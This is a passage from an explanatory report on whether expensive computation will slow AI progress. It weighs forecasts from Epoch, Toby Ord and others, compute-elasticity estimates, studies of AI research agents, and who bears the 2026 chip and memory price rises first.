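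The two leading companies therefore still have room to grow faster than the industry. In Epoch's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at 49% a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

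Companies can also devote a larger share of their compute to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch estimate, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If both proportions still held, final runs would use 5% of the company's compute and could grow 20-fold without any new chips. If they grew fivefold a year, they would reach that limit in less than two years, leaving no compute for experiments or customers.

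Epoch does not expect progress to stop abruptly when this room runs out. Companies could still add chips on flat budgets, replace old chips with better ones, and train new models with the compute they already have.

### The case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI has made steady gains only because its inputs have grown exponentially. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At 4.9-fold a year, compute grows a millionfold in just under nine years. If spending stayed flat and prices kept falling, simple arithmetic puts the time at 41 years. Better methods would shorten both times, and a small reduction in prediction error can make a model much more useful, so these figures don't directly measure the speed of AI progress.

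Ord based his early 2026 forecast on more than this relationship. Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. Developers could at first increase this training very quickly because it used little compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that it could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the model's initial training, and tenfold again after that. Further growth would require larger total budgets. He also thought benchmarks exaggerated recent progress, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

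*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that pace, matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. The forecast is close to the spending-stall case, in which compute grows 4.7 times more slowly on a logarithmic scale. The post also predicts that developers will run out of natural text at about the same time as the slowdown.

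Whitfill and colleagues estimate the timing of a slowdown using the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. If methods depend on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

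To check the model, they compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models, because versions within a family use the same methods. The time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it almost three times as long. The same exponent fitted both families fairly well over about a 10,000-fold range of compute.

If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, its growth will slow from about 2028, and AI models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years if they had to complete such tasks 80% of the time. Higher targets have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Including human researchers in the forecasting model hardly changes the result, since halving the growth of compute alone still cuts the growth of time horizons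 by about 45%.

This forecast is mainly about spending. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so progress would be delayed further if computation stopped getting cheaper. It also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute, which is one of the main points in dispute.

AI progress may not be strictly proportional to compute. Epoch's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute appears to have grown about fivefold a year in both periods. Reasoning therefore seems to have more than doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute. But reasoning models also use much more compute to answer questions, and data on the training of the leading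 closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, doubts that scale reliably improves performance. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that small models now often beat much larger ones. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes two of her examples: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models.

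These examples are strong evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against the value of compute. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens as the 70-billion-weight version. By the formula C = 6ND, that took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla took, though Chinchilla has almost nine times as many weights. Hooker's argument also weakens the case that expensive computation would slow AI down, because if extra compute brings little improvement, developers lose little when they can't afford it.

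### The case for continued progress

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if AI's share of the economy stopped rising. Progress in this spending-stall case would be rapid by most standards, but the estimate assumes that methods keep improving independently of compute. If methods instead improve in step with compute, tenfold growth would take about four years (own calculation).

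Another reason to expect progress is that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Whether this cycle can sustain itself depends partly on hardware prices. With compute per dollar growing 1.4-fold a year, a developer's spending must grow 3.5-fold a year to keep up the recent growth in training compute. If prices stall, it must grow 4.9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, which isn't enough in either case, and that outside investors provide much of the money.

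AI systems could also replace some of the missing compute by speeding up research. They already help a little: Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The important question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed number of chips. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this happens if

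(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better methods) > 1

The estimate of the first factor is the growth rate of methods divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The third factor is about 6.5 if each unit of capability is one point on Epoch's index. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

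The best available comparison comes from a survey of Anthropic engineers, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below 15%. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the condition could still be met in the near future.

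*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a more uncertain result by separating two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research it produces per unit of compute. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Progress accelerates by itself only if both capability and efficiency more than double whenever total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 3.45 doublings of capability and 1.07 of efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations.

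Both calculations are relevant to the worst case in the table, because they are about whether software could keep accelerating without any growth in hardware. But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments and training, so his 49% is probably too high if those shortages matter.

AI could also help design better chips, which would directly help make computation cheaper again. Dally's estimate of 3,000 person-years for a new GPU suggests that AI could save a lot of work. But factories and data centres would still take years to build. Tadepalli treats hardware as fixed because he thinks it is unlikely to change quickly enough to contribute to a sudden acceleration.

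### Is automated research short of compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers' work can replace compute, using the elasticity of substitution (s in the earlier discussion of memory and speed). If s is above one, careful thinking can make up for missing experiments, and AI researchers could make rapid progress with a fixed number of chips. If s is well below one, a lack of experiments would hold them back.

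Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more compute per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model. Training compute grows 4.9-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.4-fold, so such an experiment becomes 3.5 times as expensive every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

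Neither result is reliable, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In Epoch's figures for 2024, OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, rather than a third as much.

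Tests of AI agents that do research also give mixed results:

- *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that its agent improved consistently with more compute. Running many attempts in parallel was not enough, however. The agent also had to build on its best earlier results.
- *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects on H100s instead of slower GPUs. An automated reviewer's average score for the papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study blames poor experiment design.
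- *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that improve other models. More reasoning helped with easy school mathematics and programming tests. On a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more correct answer.
- *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.0 made better use of its experiments when it spent more tokens thinking about them.

These results suggest that poor judgement holds current agents back more than a lack of compute, at least on difficult problems. As their judgement improves, compute could become the bigger limit. The *TasteVal* result offers a partial way around that limit, but thinking also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but the models were already competing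 with experiments for the same chips.

### Was 2026 a test?

The prices of memory and rented computing hardware rose sharply in 2026, but in November Epoch still estimated that its capability index was growing by 14 points a year. Few people believe that expensive computation stops AI progress immediately, and this growth is evidence that it doesn't. We can infer little from it about the longer run.

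One reason is that the expected effect is small. In the three-case model, a year without price falls would reduce the index's growth from 14 points to about 12. If all computation became 30% more expensive and spending grew as usual, the index would still gain about 11 points (arithmetic). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than its predecessor, so the timing of a few releases could easily hide a shortfall of two or three points.

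Hardware purchases also take a long time to affect models. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. New chips then take from a few weeks to three months to go into service, and training and testing a model takes longer still. Many models released in 2026 must have used chips their developers bought or reserved at earlier prices. Long contracts also protected large customers from rising rents. Higher prices could therefore have a greater effect on models released in 2027 and 2028.

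The leading companies did not cut back either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices by May. If so, successful models pushed up the price of computation, so we would expect progress and high prices to occur together even if high prices slow progress. A better test would be a period when a supply problem, such as a factory closure, raised prices while demand stayed the same.

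### Who feels expensive computation first

A price rise affects companies that rent chips on short contracts almost at once. When H100 rents rose between October 2025 and March 2026, the number of hours a start-up could buy with a fixed budget fell by 28%. Companies that own their chips are better protected. Epoch AI calculates that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

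OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, but they have enough revenue and funding to outbid others. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Developers without that much money have to train smaller models or run fewer experiments. An early effect of expensive computation may therefore be a wider gap between the leading companies and other developers, which an index of the best models would not show.

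Companies outside the AI industry were among the first to complain about the memory shortage. In June 2026, CSIS reports, American trade associations for telecommunications companies, carmakers, retailers and medical device makers asked the Trump administration to deal with it. SK Hynix, the largest producer of high-bandwidth memory, had reportedly sold its entire production for the year. These buyers can't expect much relief soon, because a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production.
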